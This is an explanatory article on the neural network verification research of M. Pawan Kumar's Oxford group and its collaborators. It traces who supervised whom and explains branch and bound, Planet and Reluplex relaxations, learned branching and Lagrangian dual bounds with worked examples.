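# M. Pawan Kumar's students and collaborators, and their influence on neural network verification

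## Who studied and worked with Kumar, and where they are now

M. Pawan Kumar is a computer scientist who led the Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL) group at the University of Oxford and later moved to Google DeepMind. From 2017 onwards, he and a small group of doctoral students and close collaborators published work on neural network verification, which means proving or disproving that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. They also released verification software under the OVAL name.

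The University of Oxford's *Optimization for Vision and Learning (OVAL)* page describes a group in the Department of Engineering Science that works on optimization algorithms for computer vision and machine learning. Verification was only one use of those algorithms, so a student of Kumar's was not necessarily a verification researcher.

### What the group was trying to prove

Jingyue Lu's doctoral thesis from the group, *Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2021), gives a well-known example. A trained network classifies a photograph of a pig as "pig" with 91% confidence. When a pattern of noise, multiplied by 0.005, is added, the picture looks the same to a person, but the network classifies it as "airliner" with 99% confidence. The network therefore lacks adversarial robustness, which requires that no small change to an input, within a stated limit, changes the network's classification.

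An attack tests a network's robustness with little compute by searching for a harmful change to an image and stopping after a set time. If the search finds one, the altered image proves that the network isn't robust. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust, and Lu warns that attacks can give "a false sense of security" because a weak attack can make a vulnerable network look robust.

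Verifiers solve a minimisation problem, because there are infinitely many allowed images and they can't test each one. They look for the lowest value that the network's score for "pig" minus its score for "airliner" can take when each pixel may change by at most a fixed amount (the kind of limit Lu mostly uses). If that minimum is above zero, no allowed change can make the network label the pig an airliner. The proof is complete once the same check succeeds for every other label.

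The minimum is hard to find. The networks in this work are mostly built from ReLUs, units that compute $\max(z, 0)$. Each ReLU is either on, when it passes a positive value through, or off, when it outputs zero. A network with 100 ReLUs therefore has up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, and the margin can follow a different formula in each.

Verifiers therefore usually compute a lower bound, a number that the output provably never falls below on the given input set. A positive lower bound on the margin is enough to prove robustness, without finding the exact minimum. Verifiers get this bound by solving a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every behaviour of the network and some impossible ones. The extra behaviours can only lower the minimum, so the relaxation's minimum is still a valid lower bound.

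A toy network shows what can go wrong. Let the input $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

$$f(x) = 1.5 - \max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0).$$

Only one of the two ReLUs can be on at a time, so together they never subtract more than 1, and the true minimum is 0.5. A crude relaxation keeps only the fact that each ReLU's value lies between 0 and 1, and drops the fact that both depend on the same $x$. It allows both values to be 1 at once, which no input can achieve, so the lower bound falls to −0.5. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output is always positive.

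A complete verifier can prove or disprove any property, given enough time. The crude relaxation is not complete. Kumar's group closed such gaps with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

### The doctoral students

Credit for this work depends on each person's relationship to Kumar. He supervised some students alone and others with a colleague, and some of the best-known researchers on the papers were never his students.

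The title pages of Lu's and Florian Jaeckle's theses name only Kumar as supervisor. Lu worked on both the branching and bounding parts of branch and bound, including a learned method for choosing where to split, and built datasets for comparing verifiers. She also developed ATLAS, an algorithm that trains robust networks with weak attacks, which need less compute than strong ones.

In *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Jaeckle (2022) used graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, to steer attacks on other neural networks, to narrow an attack's search after earlier failures, and to compute lower bounds for a complete verifier. In his acknowledgements, he thanks Kumar for introducing him to AI robustness.

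Alessandro De Palma was supervised at Oxford by Kumar and Philip Torr, who runs a large computer vision group in the same department. Oxford's record for De Palma's 2023 thesis, *Efficient neural network verification and training*, lists Kumar under his other surname, as "Mudigonda, P", so a search of thesis records for "Kumar" alone will miss De Palma. The surname also appears on dblp's page for Rudy Bunel, which lists "Pawan Kumar Mudigonda" as the last author of a 2018 verification paper. A library catalogue entry for *Branch and bound for piecewise linear neural network verification* (Bunel, Mudigonda and colleagues, 2020) has "Mudigonda, P" where dblp has M. Pawan Kumar.

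De Palma's thesis covers fast algorithms for lower bounds, a highly parallel branch-and-bound program built around them, and a way to train networks that are easier to verify. He released the verification code as part of the OVAL framework. He writes in the abstract that these contributions "proved to be influential" for later algorithms, but this is his own assessment and needs checking against the later verifiers.

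Rudy Bunel came before all of these. In *Formal verification of neural networks* (2019), he treated verification as an optimization problem and used that view to compare existing methods and speed them up. His supervision is harder to confirm than De Palma's, because Oxford's online record of the work has three supervisor entries with no names shown, and a library copy of the record gives only "Kumar, P".

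Torr is very probably the second supervisor, because the Torr Vision Group lists Bunel among its doctoral graduates. The third could be Pushmeet Kohli, who often co-authored papers with Bunel during the doctorate and spent a decade at Microsoft Research, which funded Bunel's studentship. This evidence is circumstantial, and no record confirms that Kohli was a supervisor. Either way, Bunel's thesis was not solely the product of Kumar's group.

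Leonard Berrada writes on his homepage that he did his doctorate under Kumar and Andrew Zisserman, another Oxford computer vision professor. His page on the ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists four conference papers by Berrada, Zisserman and Kumar between 2017 and 2020, but all four are about training (loss functions, optimization methods and the like), not verification.

Berrada's examiners accepted his thesis on 25 February 2020, and in March he joined DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team. His verification paper, on properties that involve probabilities, followed in 2021, with Kumar as the last of eight authors. It makes sense to count Berrada as Kumar's student but the paper as a collaboration from Berrada's time at DeepMind, because listing it as student work from OVAL would give the Oxford group too much credit.

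### Torr, Kohli and Dvijotham

Kumar's ties to Torr and Kohli go back to his student days. Torr's group lists both Kumar and Kohli among its graduated doctoral students, and all three were senior researchers on the early verification papers.

The two Oxford groups also shared junior people. Jaeckle thanks nine OVAL colleagues by first name. Four of the names match graduates of Torr's group who wrote papers with Kumar (Bunel, Alban Desmaison, Harkirat Singh Behl and Francisco Eiras), and a fifth matches Alasdair Paren, whom Torr's group lists as a former member. Torr's list is incomplete, since it leaves out De Palma, whose Oxford record lists Torr as one of his supervisors.

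Before the verification work, Bunel, Desmaison, Kumar, Kohli and Torr published together in 2016 and 2017 on image labelling and on programs that rewrite other programs. Their first paper on verification, *Piecewise Linear Neural Network verification: A comparative study*, appeared in November 2017.

The author lists on dblp show who worked on each later paper. Kumar and Bunel are on every paper in this table, and the last column lists only the other co-authors discussed here.

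| Year | Paper | Also among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification | Torr, Kohli |
| 2020 | Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification | Lu, Torr, Kohli |
| 2020 | Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification | De Palma, Dvijotham, Kohli, Torr |
| 2021 | Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets | De Palma, Torr |
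| 2021 | Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition | De Palma, Dvijotham, Kohli, Torr |
| 2021 | Make Sure You're Unsure | Berrada, Dvijotham |
| 2022 | IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound | De Palma, Dvijotham |
| 2024 | Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations | De Palma, Dvijotham |
| 2024 | Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks | Dvijotham, Torr |
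| 2024 | Verified Neural Compressed Sensing | De Palma, Dvijotham |

Because this is Bunel's bibliography, it can't show papers that Kumar wrote without him. Jaeckle, for instance, never appears.

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham first appears in the table in 2020, later than Torr and Kohli, and is on every paper after that except the one on the convex barrier. In 2018 and 2019 he had already written three other papers on verification and verified training with Bunel and Kohli, without Kumar or Torr. Bunel and Kohli were therefore part of a second line of work alongside the Oxford one, and either could have been the link between the two. A verification paper co-written by Bunel is also not necessarily a product of Kumar's group.

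### What they have said about safety

In the abstract of a 2019 tutorial, *Neural Network Verification*, Kumar calls formal verification "a key step" in deploying neural networks that would replace humans. He points to projects including autonomous navigation and personalised medicine, where a wrong decision carries a high risk. A verifier, he writes, should either prove that the network has the desired property or produce a counter-example showing that it does not.

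His students gave similar reasons in their theses. Lu names health care, finance and self-driving cars as areas where brittle networks could do serious damage. Jaeckle argues that the usual practice of testing a network on held-out data is not enough when the application needs robustness. De Palma has a wider set of concerns, including fairness, privacy and explainability. Bunel writes that the growing number of deployed systems makes methods for verifying their behaviour "crucial". These statements are all about networks with a fixed job in a particular application, not the risks of more general AI systems.

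Several of the same people, including Bunel and Dvijotham, later pointed out a limit of this approach in *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024). Robustness is only a partial specification, so a network can satisfy it and still give wrong answers. For most tasks, nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible input, so the researchers chose a task where that is possible.

The task is compressed sensing, which means recovering a list of $n$ numbers from fewer than $n$ measurements when most of the numbers are zero. Their network receives the measurements and outputs one score per position. The score should be positive if the number at that position is non-zero and negative if it is zero. To prove the network correct, a verifier must show that every score has the right sign for every allowed list.

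Bunel and colleagues avoid checking each pattern of non-zero positions separately, which would mean more than two million cases for five non-zero entries among 50. They use a shortcut for the basic step inside the verifier, which is minimising a weighted sum $c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$ over all allowed lists. If exactly $l$ entries are non-zero and each of those lies between $\epsilon$ and 1, a non-zero entry with a positive weight contributes least at $\epsilon$, and one with a negative weight contributes least at 1. The verifier therefore calculates the smallest contribution for each position and adds up the $l$ lowest. With weights 2, −1 and 3, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two non-zero entries, the smallest contributions are 0.2, −1 and 0.3, so the minimum is −0.8.

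They proved networks correct for lists of up to 50 numbers. They say these were the first neural networks with an automatically generated proof of correctness for a precise computational task. This is a step beyond verifying robustness, though the problems are small.

### Later posts and later work

The compressed sensing paper lists Kumar, Bunel and Dvijotham at Google DeepMind as of May 2024, and De Palma at Inria, the French computer science institute.

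Kumar's best-known work from his Google DeepMind years is FunSearch, which has little to do with verification. He and Kohli both worked on *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), the paper that introduced it. FunSearch pairs a large language model with an evaluator. The model is given two earlier programs and writes a new one, the evaluator runs and scores it, and a database stores the correct programs for use in later rounds. The database holds several separate populations of programs. Every four hours, FunSearch discards the worse half of the populations and restarts each one with a good program from a surviving population.

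One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the most points that fit in a certain kind of grid with no three of them on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, though in only four of 140 runs. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. FunSearch is linked to the older Oxford work through the papers on programs, not the papers on verification. In 2017, Bunel, Desmaison, Kumar, Torr and Kohli published *Learning to superoptimize programs*, on finding faster versions of existing code, and the FunSearch paper discusses machine learning for that problem as related research.

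*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a white paper published in May 2025, describes a coding agent in which language models repeatedly edit an algorithm to improve it. Kumar and Kohli are again both authors, and the paper is the latest dated evidence of Kumar's post at Google DeepMind. The agent is in regular use. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it helps design the company's next AI chips, and that in two days it found better rules for managing cache memory, work that had previously taken people months.

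Kohli holds the most senior position of the group. According to Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* page, he is Chief Scientist of Google Cloud and a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where he founded and leads the unit for AI in science. His team developed AlphaEvolve and SynthID, Google's system for watermarking AI output.

Bunel next appears on *SynthID-Image* (October 2025), a paper about invisible marks in images that a detector can pick up later. The publication index rankdblp lists Sven Gowal as first author, Bunel as second and Kohli as last. Gowal also co-authored Berrada's 2021 verification paper, so some of the old collaborations have continued on a different subject.

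Berrada says on his homepage that he is a research scientist in DeepMind's Robust and Verified AI team, but the newest paper there is from 2022, so this may be out of date. ML Anthology lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Kohli and others on privacy in AI assistants that fill in forms.

De Palma is an Assistant Professor in Data Science at the London School of Economics, after postdoctoral posts at Imperial College London and Inria. According to the LSE's *Dr Alessandro De Palma* page, much of his research involves proving and enforcing safety properties of neural networks. Of the former students whose posts are known, he is the only one clearly still working on verification.

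Dvijotham's last confirmed affiliation is Google DeepMind, in May 2024. The last dated records for Lu and Jaeckle are their theses, from 2021 and 2022, and neither thesis mentions a job to follow. The current positions of all three are unconfirmed.

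## Branch and bound as a common description of verifiers

By 2017 several programs could verify small ReLU networks, but their methods came from different fields and were hard to compare. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that leading verifiers were versions of branch and bound, an optimization method from 1960. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, and a longer journal version with Lu followed in 2020.

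### From a property to the sign of a minimum

The first step is to put every property into the same form. Suppose the property is that a weighted sum of the network's outputs, $c^\top \hat{x}$, exceeds a threshold $t$ for every allowed input. The verifier adds a final layer that computes $c^\top \hat{x} - t$. As in the example of the pig and the airliner, the property holds exactly when the minimum of this new output is positive. If the minimum is zero or below, the input that produces it is a counter-example.

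To rule out all the wrong labels for an image at once, the verifier needs the smallest of several margins. A few extra ReLUs can compute it, because $\min(p, q) = p - \max(p - q, 0)$.

Bunel and colleagues concede that this rewriting doesn't make the problem easier. Finding the minimum is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. But one procedure can now handle every property of this kind.

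### The algorithm on a small network

The verifier keeps a list of open cases. At the start the list holds a single case, the whole input set. The verifier then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a case from the list. The Oxford programs pick the one with the smallest lower bound.
2. Split it in two, for example into inputs that switch a certain ReLU on and inputs that switch it off.
3. Compute an upper bound on the minimum in each new case. The network's output at any one input in the case will do, since the minimum can't be higher than that. If the output is zero or below, the input is a counter-example and the search stops.
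4. Compute a lower bound in each new case by solving a relaxation. If the bound is positive, no counter-example can be there, so discard the case. Otherwise put it on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property is true. Splitting on ReLUs guarantees that the search ends, because once every ReLU in a case is fixed, only linear conditions remain and a standard solver can find the exact minimum. In the worst case, the search must visit every on-off pattern, so the method is practical only if it discards most cases early.

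The 2020 paper works through a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both lie between −2 and 2:

$$a = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0), \qquad b = \max(-x_1 - x_2, 0), \qquad y = -a - b.$$

The claim is that $y > -5$. The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each quantity. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between −4 and 4, and so does its negative. Each ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and 4, which gives $y \ge -8$, a bound too weak to prove the claim.

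Splitting on $a$ gives two cases. In the first, the split constraint is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, so $a = x_1 + x_2$, which is at most 4. The same constraint makes the input of $b$ zero or negative, so $b = 0$ and $y \ge -4$. In the second, $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, so $a = 0$, $b$ is at most 4, and again $y \ge -4$. Both bounds are above −5, so one split is enough to prove the claim.

The proof depends on using the split constraint to bound both $a$ and $b$. If a verifier used it only on $a$, $b$ could still reach 4 in the first case, and the bound there would stay at −8.

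### Reluplex and Planet as special cases

A branch-and-bound verifier needs an order for examining cases, a rule for splitting them and a method for bounding them. Bunel and colleagues identified these parts in two verifiers from 2017, Reluplex (by Guy Katz and colleagues) and Planet (by Ruediger Ehlers). Both use satisfiability solvers, programs that search for values meeting a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The conditions describe a counter-example to the property being verified, so if no values meet them, the property is true.

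Reluplex assigns a value to every quantity in the network, even if some values contradict each other, and repairs the contradictions one at a time. On the small network, it starts with every value at zero. To reach $y = -5$, it sets $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ while both inputs are still zero, which is impossible in the real network. It then repairs $b$ by setting the input of its ReLU to 4. This forces $x_1 = x_2 = -2$, where $a$ should be 0 but is still 1.

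Such repairs can go on forever, so Reluplex's splitting rule is to split any ReLU it has repaired too often. Its relaxation keeps only the linear conditions, and Reluplex discards a case when no values satisfy them. The repairs are a search for an upper bound below zero.

Planet instead fixes ReLUs as on or off one by one, and checks after each choice whether the pattern so far is still possible. It makes the same kind of split as Reluplex but has no rule for which ReLU to take first. Its relaxation is tighter, though. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, Reluplex lets the output be anything from $\max(z, 0)$ up to $u$. Planet lowers the ceiling to a sloping line:

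$$\text{output} \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

On the small network, $l = -4$ and $u = 4$, so $a \le (x_1 + x_2 + 4)/2$ and $b \le (-x_1 - x_2 + 4)/2$. Adding these bounds gives $a + b \le 4$, so $y \ge -4$ and Planet needs no split. (The 2020 paper prints this bound as −3, which must be a mistake, since $y = -4$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 2$.) Reluplex's relaxation allows $a = b = 4$ and gives only $y \ge -8$.

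### More than a new description?

Describing verifiers as branch and bound separates them into parts that researchers can replace one at a time, as the Oxford group did. The new terms alone, such as calling repairs an upper bound, did not make the tools that Katz and Ehlers had already built any faster.

Their best program for small networks, BaBSB, keeps Planet's relaxation but recomputes it in every new case, where narrower ranges lower the sloping line. It splits an input's range rather than a ReLU. To choose the input, it bounds each possible split with a quick, loose method that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had designed for training robust networks, and takes the split with the best result.

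The speed-up of "almost two orders of magnitude", or nearly a hundredfold, comes from one benchmark, ACAS. It has 188 properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools, settled 79.26% of the properties (149) in two hours per property. BaBSB settled 98.40% (185) in one hour and reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time.

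The CollisionDetection benchmark has 500 properties of a shallow network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Most of the tools finished in about ten seconds, and Reluplex and Planet were among the fastest. The group built the 27 problems in PCAMNIST by varying one feature of a network at a time, and no method in the 2018 paper solved more than half of them.

The ACAS comparison is also uneven, because Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, a free solver for linear problems, while the Oxford programs used Gurobi, a commercial one that may be faster. Bunel and colleagues warn readers about this. The solvers can't explain the whole gap, because BaBSB was slower per case, at 1.81 seconds against 0.30 for Reluplex, and did better overall by needing far fewer cases. The clearest evidence comes from comparing BaBSB with a version that simply halves the widest input range. Both used Gurobi and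 the same bounds, and BaBSB's better choice of input cut the number of cases about tenfold. The new combination therefore brought a real gain, although its exact size is uncertain.

### Splitting on inputs or on ReLUs

Splitting an input range is simple, and it tightens the bounds in every layer. It works well with five inputs, but an MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. BaBSB must try every pixel before each split. The pixels are also only a small share of the possible places to split.

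The 2020 paper therefore introduced BaBSR, which splits on ReLUs and uses a cheap score to choose among them. Let the ReLU's input lie between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and let $\beta$ be its bias, the constant that the network adds to that input. Let $\nu$ measure the ReLU's estimated effect on the final output, with a positive sign if raising the ReLU lowers the output. With $r = u/(u - l)$, the score is

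$$s = \left|\, \min\big(r\nu\beta,\ (r - 1)\nu\beta\big) - \frac{ul}{u - l}\max(\nu, 0) \,\right|.$$

The last term is the slack that the relaxation adds at this ReLU, weighted by its effect on the output, and a split removes that slack. The first term estimates how the bias's contribution to the bound changes when the ReLU is off or on, and keeps the worse change. For example, if $l = -1$, $u = 3$, $\nu = 2$ and $\beta = 0.4$, then $r = 0.75$. The two bias changes are 0.6 and −0.2, the slack term is 1.5, and the score is 1.3. BaBSR splits the ReLU with the highest score.

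One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the ReLUs. This is fast, but the scores ignore how a split changes the other ReLUs. BaBSR also uses rough bounds for the hidden layers, so it may need more splits, but each one takes little computation.

The group tested it on two MNIST networks, one with 4,804 ReLUs and a reduced one with 1,226. They compared it mainly with MIPplanet, which uses Gurobi to solve the whole problem with a binary variable for each ReLU. On properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds, Reluplex and Planet solved none in that time, and BaBSB did much worse than MIPplanet. BaBSR clearly outperformed MIPplanet on the larger network. On the smaller one, it did better on easy properties and slightly worse on the hardest.

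Bunel and colleagues suspect that the score becomes unreliable after many splits. The problem would be worse on the smaller network, where computing each bound takes only 0.17 seconds, so the search goes much deeper before time runs out.

They also built a test set, TwinStream, that shows a weakness in the score. Each of its 81 networks contains two identical copies of a smaller random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The output always equals that constant, so the property is true by design. Fixing a ReLU in one copy also fixes the matching ReLU in the other, but the score doesn't include this effect. BaBSR did poorly on TwinStream, and MIPplanet did best.

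### Learning where to split

A much better rule, strong branching, already existed, but it was slow. It tries each candidate split, computes the bounds that would result and keeps the best split. In one typical case with 1,300 undecided ReLUs, testing about 140 of them took some 200 seconds, so testing them all would take around half an hour for a single decision. Lu gives this as the reason for next training a network to make similar choices quickly.

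Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, used a graph neural network to choose which ReLU to split. Its graph is the network under test, with a node for each input, each ReLU and the output, and edges that carry the original weights. Each node starts with information such as its bounds and bias, and a list of 64 zeros. The graph network updates these lists layer by layer in two rounds, each with a forward pass and then a backward pass. The forward pass reflects how earlier layers determine a ReLU's bounds, and the backward pass carries information about the layers that a split would affect. A final function turns each list into a score, and the verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score. Nodes of the same type share update rules, so the trained model also runs on networks of other sizes.

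For training, Lu and Kumar measured how much each split improved the lower bound. If a case has the negative bound $L$ and its two halves have bounds $L_1$ and $L_2$, the improvement is

$$m = \frac{\min(L_1, 0) + \min(L_2, 0) - 2L}{-2L}.$$

A split that settles both halves scores 1, and one that changes nothing scores 0. With $L = -4$, $L_1 = -1$ and $L_2 = 0.5$, the score is 7/8. The graph network learned to rank good splits above poor ones, not to predict $m$ itself. If its choice scores less than 0.2, the verifier also tries BaBSR's choice and keeps the better of the two. On average, the graph network made over 93% of the decisions. A bad choice wastes time but can't make a proof wrong, because the two halves of any split still cover the whole case.

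The test networks classify CIFAR-10 images, small colour photographs in ten classes. The Base network has 3,172 ReLUs, Wide has 6,244 and Deep has 6,756. For each image, Lu and Kumar picked a wrong label at random and used BaBSR to search for the size of pixel change at which the property was only just provable. With one fixed size for all images, many properties would be trivial to prove or quickly disproved by an attack, and neither kind is much of a test of a verifier's lower bounds. The drawback is that BaBSR's limits determine which properties count as hard.

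The table gives averages per property, with the number of properties in brackets. The two methods differ only in how they choose splits.

| Test set | Time, BaBSR | Time, graph network | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy (467) | 545 s | 273 s | 579 | 286 |
| Base, medium (773) | 1,370 s | 592 s | 1,405 | 583 |
| Base, hard (426) | 3,128 s | 1,577 s | 2,494 | 995 |
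| Wide (300) | 4,137 s | 2,368 s | 843 | 387 |
| Deep (250) | 4,016 s | 2,309 s | 417 | 209 |

Lu and Kumar summarise this as a cut of roughly 50% in both branches and time, which is fair for the Base network. On the two larger networks, branches fell by half or more, but time fell by about 43%. That is still a good result, given that they trained the model only on easy properties of the Base network.

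Training used 17,958 examples, which at 200 seconds each would take about 1,000 hours to produce on one processor. Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021), in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, give a lower figure for producing the data, under 24 hours on ten processors, plus about six hours to train the model. On either figure, training is worthwhile only for someone with many properties to verify.

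The model also doesn't carry over to other kinds of image. BaBSR beat the CIFAR-trained model on all 20 MNIST properties. Even a model trained on MNIST was slower than MIPplanet on the smallest MNIST network, averaging 623 seconds against 411, though MIPplanet timed out on most properties of the larger networks.

Jaeckle and colleagues added a second graph network that helps compute the lower bounds, which took another 72 hours to prepare. With both graph networks, the average time on Base fell to 131 seconds, against 1,588 for BaBSR with Gurobi. Much of that gap comes from hardware, because the new program ran on a GPU and the old one on a single CPU core. The group's own GPU version without learning is a fairer baseline. It averaged 277 seconds on Base, 624 on Wide and 242 on Deep, compared with 131, 269 and 76 for the learned version. Jaeckle and colleagues also released the CIFAR-10 problems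 as the OVAL verification dataset.

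## Dual bounds and how they made the search faster

A good splitting rule reduces the number of cases, but the verifier still has to bound each one, and in BaBSR that step took most of the time. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a faster way to compute bounds, developed at DeepMind rather than Oxford. Kohli was a co-author. Bunel appears only in the acknowledgements, for his comments.

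### Why linear programs were slow

BaBSR gave each case to Gurobi as a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear conditions. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) list several drawbacks of this approach in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. Many solvers give a valid bound only when they finish, because an unfinished minimisation returns a number above the minimum. Gurobi's dual simplex method avoids this, but each step takes a lot of computation. When the researchers stopped it early, the bounds became much worse and the running time hardly fell. General solvers also make little use of the structure of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image.

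The average time per case on the three test networks works out at about 1.2 seconds for Base, 4.6 for Wide and 10 for Deep. At ten seconds per case, an hour allows only 360 cases. BaBSR with Gurobi ran out of time on about half of the properties of the two larger networks.

### Charging for broken equations

Dvijotham and colleagues removed the equations that link one layer to the next and charged for breaking them instead. Each equation gets a multiplier, which is the price per unit of error. A real input breaks no equations, so it pays nothing and its output stays the same. The new problem is therefore a relaxation, and its minimum is a valid lower bound. This is true for any multipliers, so a verifier can stop adjusting them at any moment and still have a valid dual bound. (The 2018 paper looks for the largest violation of a property, so its bounds are upper bounds and its signs are reversed.)

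The small network from the previous section shows how this works. Both $a$ and $b$ depend on $x_1 + x_2$, which lies between −4 and 4. A simplified dual gives each its own copy of that sum, $z$ for $a$ and $w$ for $b$, and charges $\rho(z - w)$ when the copies disagree. The bound is then

$$\min_{z}\,\big[-\max(z, 0) + \rho z\big] \;+\; \min_{w}\,\big[-\max(-w, 0) - \rho w\big],$$

where $z$ and $w$ can each be anything from −4 to 4. Both functions consist of straight pieces, so it is enough to try −4, 0 and 4.

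| Multiplier $\rho$ | Lower bound on $y$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −8 |
| 0.25 | −6 |
| 0.4 | −4.8 |
| 0.5 | −4 |

With $\rho = 0$, disagreement adds nothing to the objective. The minimum is at $z = 4$ and $w = -4$, and the bound is −8, the same as interval arithmetic gave. At 0.4, the same disagreement adds 3.2, which raises the bound to −4.8. This already proves that $y > -5$, so the verifier can stop without finding the best multiplier, 0.5. Multipliers above 0.5 give a worse bound (−4.8 at 0.6), but it is still valid.

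The best bound, −4, is the same one that Planet's relaxation gave. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks their dual is equivalent to the dual of Planet's linear program, so with the best multipliers it gives the same bound as solving that program exactly. Their dual is faster to solve because removing the equations leaves a separate, easy problem for each neuron.

Their own experiments were mostly on networks with smooth units such as sigmoids, which many earlier verifiers couldn't handle. With 300 seconds per problem, their bounds nearly matched the best attacks for changes of up to two pixel levels. They did no splitting, so the method was not a complete verifier.

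### Lagrangian decomposition

Bunel and colleagues put a dual of this kind inside branch and bound. They started from Planet's relaxation and cut the network between layers, not between two ReLUs as in the small example. The inputs to the ReLUs in layer $k$ have two roles, as the output of the linear step before and as the input to the ReLUs themselves. Each role gets its own copy, $\hat z_{A,k}$ for the output and $\hat z_{B,k}$ for the input. With $\hat z_{A,n}$ as the network's final output, the bound is

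$$q(\rho) = \min\; \hat z_{A,n} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \rho_k^\top\big(\hat z_{B,k} - \hat z_{A,k}\big).$$

The minimization splits into one problem per layer. For the first, the verifier sets each pixel to its highest or lowest allowed value, depending on the sign of its weight. In later layers, Planet's relaxation of an undecided ReLU is a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, written as (input, output). A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, so the verifier tries all three and keeps the lowest value.

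It then changes each multiplier in proportion to the remaining disagreement:

$$\rho_k \leftarrow \rho_k + \alpha\big(\hat z_{B,k} - \hat z_{A,k}\big).$$

In the small example, the copies differ by 8 at $\rho = 0$, so a step size $\alpha$ of 0.05 moves the multiplier to 0.4 in one step. A second step of the same size would overshoot to 0.8, where the bound is only −6.4. The group therefore made the steps smaller as the search went on. They also built a second solver, Proximal, which penalizes the squared difference between the copies. It can calculate the best step size inside each round, but each round takes longer.

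These computations suit GPUs well. Computing a layer's output is the forward pass of an ordinary network, and multiplying the multipliers by the weights is like the backward pass in training, so the group could use existing fast code. The program also bounded many cases at once, 300 for the Base network and 200 for the larger ones. It started each new case from its parent's multipliers, which were still valid and usually close to good values.

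The decomposition needs fewer multipliers than the 2018 dual. Bunel and colleagues proved that, for the multipliers the two duals share, the decomposition's bound is at least as high. Both duals have the same best bound, so the decomposition's advantage is getting close to it sooner. Part of this idea had appeared outside the group in 2019, when Salman and colleagues described an equivalent change to the 2018 dual, but they did not study how it affected solvers of this kind.

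The group ran BaBSR with each bounding method on Lu and Kumar's CIFAR-10 problems, limiting each property to one hour. The table gives average times.

| Bounding method in BaBSR | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 1,589 s | 2,912 s | 3,007 s |
| The 2018 dual | 427 s | 1,049 s | 509 s |
| Decomposition, Proximal solver | 369 s | 891 s | 385 s |

Most of the gain came from using any dual on a GPU rather than from the decomposition. The group's own implementation of the 2018 dual was about three to six times as fast as Gurobi, and the decomposition saved another 14% to 24%. When the group later tested fewer properties and gave Gurobi six processor cores instead of one, Proximal was about 1.7 times as fast as Gurobi on Base, 2.5 times on Wide and 3.8 times on Deep.

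Checking the corners of each triangle separately is fast, but it ignores how neurons in the same layer depend on each other. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, call this a key drawback of Lagrangian methods. They keep the decomposition but add zonotopes, shapes that capture some of this dependence. This splits the problem into a series of subproblems over two-layer networks, which are still hard to solve exactly, so they relax those as well. They report tighter bounds in less time than both linear programs and earlier Lagrangian methods. None of them was in Kumar's group, so the paper is direct evidence that outsiders built on the decomposition.

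### Getting past the convex barrier

A dual of Planet's relaxation can't give a tighter bound than that relaxation's best bound, however good the multipliers are. Researchers call this limit the convex barrier. De Palma, Behl and colleagues got past it in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) by using a tighter relaxation that Anderson and colleagues had published.

Planet's limits on a ReLU depend only on the total going into it. The tighter relaxation also uses the separate inputs that make up the total. Take $a = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0)$ again, at the point $x_1 = -2$, $x_2 = 2$. The true value of $a$ is 0, but the total is 0 as well, and there Planet's sloping line allows $a$ to be as high as 2. The tighter relaxation adds two constraints,

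$$a \le x_1 + 2 \quad\text{and}\quad a \le x_2 + 2,$$

and the first one forces $a$ down to 0.

Every way of choosing some, but not all, of a ReLU's inputs gives one extra constraint. Two inputs give two constraints, but 100 inputs give $2^{100} - 2$, far too many to list. Anderson and colleagues avoided listing them by using a quick calculation on each input to find the constraint that any given point breaks most badly.

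The Oxford solver, Active Set, uses this shortcut to keep only a few constraints. It first improves the multipliers for a relaxation equivalent to Planet's, then repeatedly adds the constraints that its current solution violates most and improves the multipliers again. In the main bounding experiments, the group added two constraints per neuron every 450 rounds, up to seven. Leaving out the rest is safe because it amounts to setting their multipliers to zero, and a dual bound is valid for any permitted multipliers.

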